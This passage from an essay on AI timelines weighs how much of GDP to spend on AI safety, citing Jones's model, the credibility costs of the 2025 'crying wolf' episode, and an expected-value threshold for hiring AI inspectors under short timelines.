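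In the model, the best share of GDP to spend each year rises by about two thirds, from 10.2% if the danger is 20 years away to 16.9% if it is five years away. Total spending falls from about two years' worth of GDP to about ten months' worth, because there are fewer years in which to spend. A much shorter timeline therefore justifies spending more each year, but nowhere near all of GDP.

These percentages depend on guesses about how effective spending is. If it were a fifth as effective as in the main version, the best share would be zero. Jones also assumes that a dollar achieves as much with a five-year deadline as with a 20-year one, which isn't true of research that has to be done in sequence. When Gilson (2026) interviewed him for Stanford's business school, Jones said he couldn't give the exact figure.

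Even 1% of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, more than a thousand times the rough figure of $220 million for all of today's AI safety researchers. Jones's estimates therefore support spending far more than we do now, though the field could not absorb that much money quickly. By his estimates, even a society with no interest in trillions of future people should spend a lot, which answers part of AlgorithmWatch's objection. But his probabilities are as uncertain as anyone else's.

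### When the date is wrong

Events in 2025 gave a small preview of what happens when people stop believing that AGI will arrive soon. In April, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt said that AGI would arrive within three to five years. On 9 August, the White House adviser David Sacks said that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Fortune (2025) described his argument as mainly against the idea that one leading model would suddenly race ahead of all the others, so he was disputing foom more than an early date. Two weeks later, Fortune reported that Schmidt was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

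Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) joked that people revised their timelines that year "before the ink dried", and used *AI 2027* as an example, although 2027 was still more than a year away. The people who gave the warnings lost credibility before anyone could know whether they were right, partly because of a claim about takeoff that many of them hadn't made.

The loss of standing didn't last long. 80,000 Hours noted that in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting that an intelligence explosion was imminent. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, published in Obsolete, reports interviews with several of the people who had given the warnings, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and says they were still worried despite the change of mood. But their standing recovered because AI progressed rapidly. If progress had stalled for ten years, officials might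 have remembered 2025 very differently.

Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, thinks the warnings did a different kind of damage by making AI companies far more powerful than they deserved to be, because people believed promises the companies had yet to fulfil. He also thinks society should work much harder on AI safety, and that even 10 to 20 years is not a lot of time. His criticism of the warnings is plausible, since the claim that AI will soon decide the future also helps AI companies sell shares. But investors were hearing the same claim from the companies, so it's hard to say how much the warnings added.

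In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) report ten studies on false alarms with 5,342 people, including AI researchers and local policymakers. People were reluctant to warn about unlikely but very large risks because they expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasting resources. This fear had some basis, since participants found a decision to warn less justifiable if the disaster didn't happen, and so did judges and lawyers. But people who gave warnings lost less trust if they had said how likely the disaster was. Most of these were reactions to imagined cases, so they may not predict how voters would treat AI researchers in 2035.

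Similarly, Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports research that found people are more likely to trust and follow a weather warning that includes a probability. After a few hundred storms, anyone can check whether forecasters' 30% warnings come true about 30% of the time, but seed AI will arrive at most once, so warnings about it can't be checked this way. Someone who warns about seed AI can partly make up for this by also publishing forecasts that others can check within a year, such as how long a task AIs will be able to complete. But including a probability makes a warning less useful for persuading people to put all their effort into AI risk.

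The personal harm from planning around an early date that proves wrong is harder to measure. A researcher who works 30% harder for three years because she expects AI to arrive by then gains 0.9 years of extra work. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI doesn't arrive in time, and that overwork adds 20 percentage points to her chance of leaving the field at that point, with 12 useful years ahead of her. The expected loss is 0.7 × 0.2 × 12, or about 1.7 years. The extra work is worthwhile only if a year of work now is worth almost twice as much as a later one. That might be true for someone who secures an AI company's models, but for many people it isn't.

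Interrupting training also does more harm when the training is hard to resume. A biologist who takes a year's leave from a doctorate on pandemic prevention to work on AI can go back if progress slows. If she gives up her place and her funding, she may never qualify, and what she learned about the AIs of 2027 may be out of date by 2035.

### The cost of being unprepared

AI progress can also outpace forecasts. The experts the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in spring 2026 underestimated how quickly AIs' time horizons would grow, and a government that had planned around their forecast would already have been behind.

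Suppose preparing for an early date costs *c* in lost work elsewhere if AI comes late, and avoids a loss of *b* if AI comes early. Preparing is worthwhile if *p*, the probability of the early date, satisfies *p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means that

*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*)

If being unprepared is ten times as bad as preparing for nothing, preparing is worthwhile when the chance of a short timeline is above about 9%. For the first few hundred inspectors and security engineers, the threshold is probably much lower, because they cost little to hire and lacking them would do a lot of harm if the timeline were short. A government that thinks a short timeline is unlikely, but takes the possibility seriously, still has good reason to hire them.

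As more effort goes into AI risk, the probability of an early date has to be higher to justify adding more. The ten-thousandth inspector prevents less harm than the first, and to hire her the government may have to close a laboratory that monitors for new diseases. If the benefit is then only a fifth of the loss, the probability has to exceed 83%, but the highest defensible probability that an AI will be able to do all the research at a leading company by the end of 2028 is about 60%.
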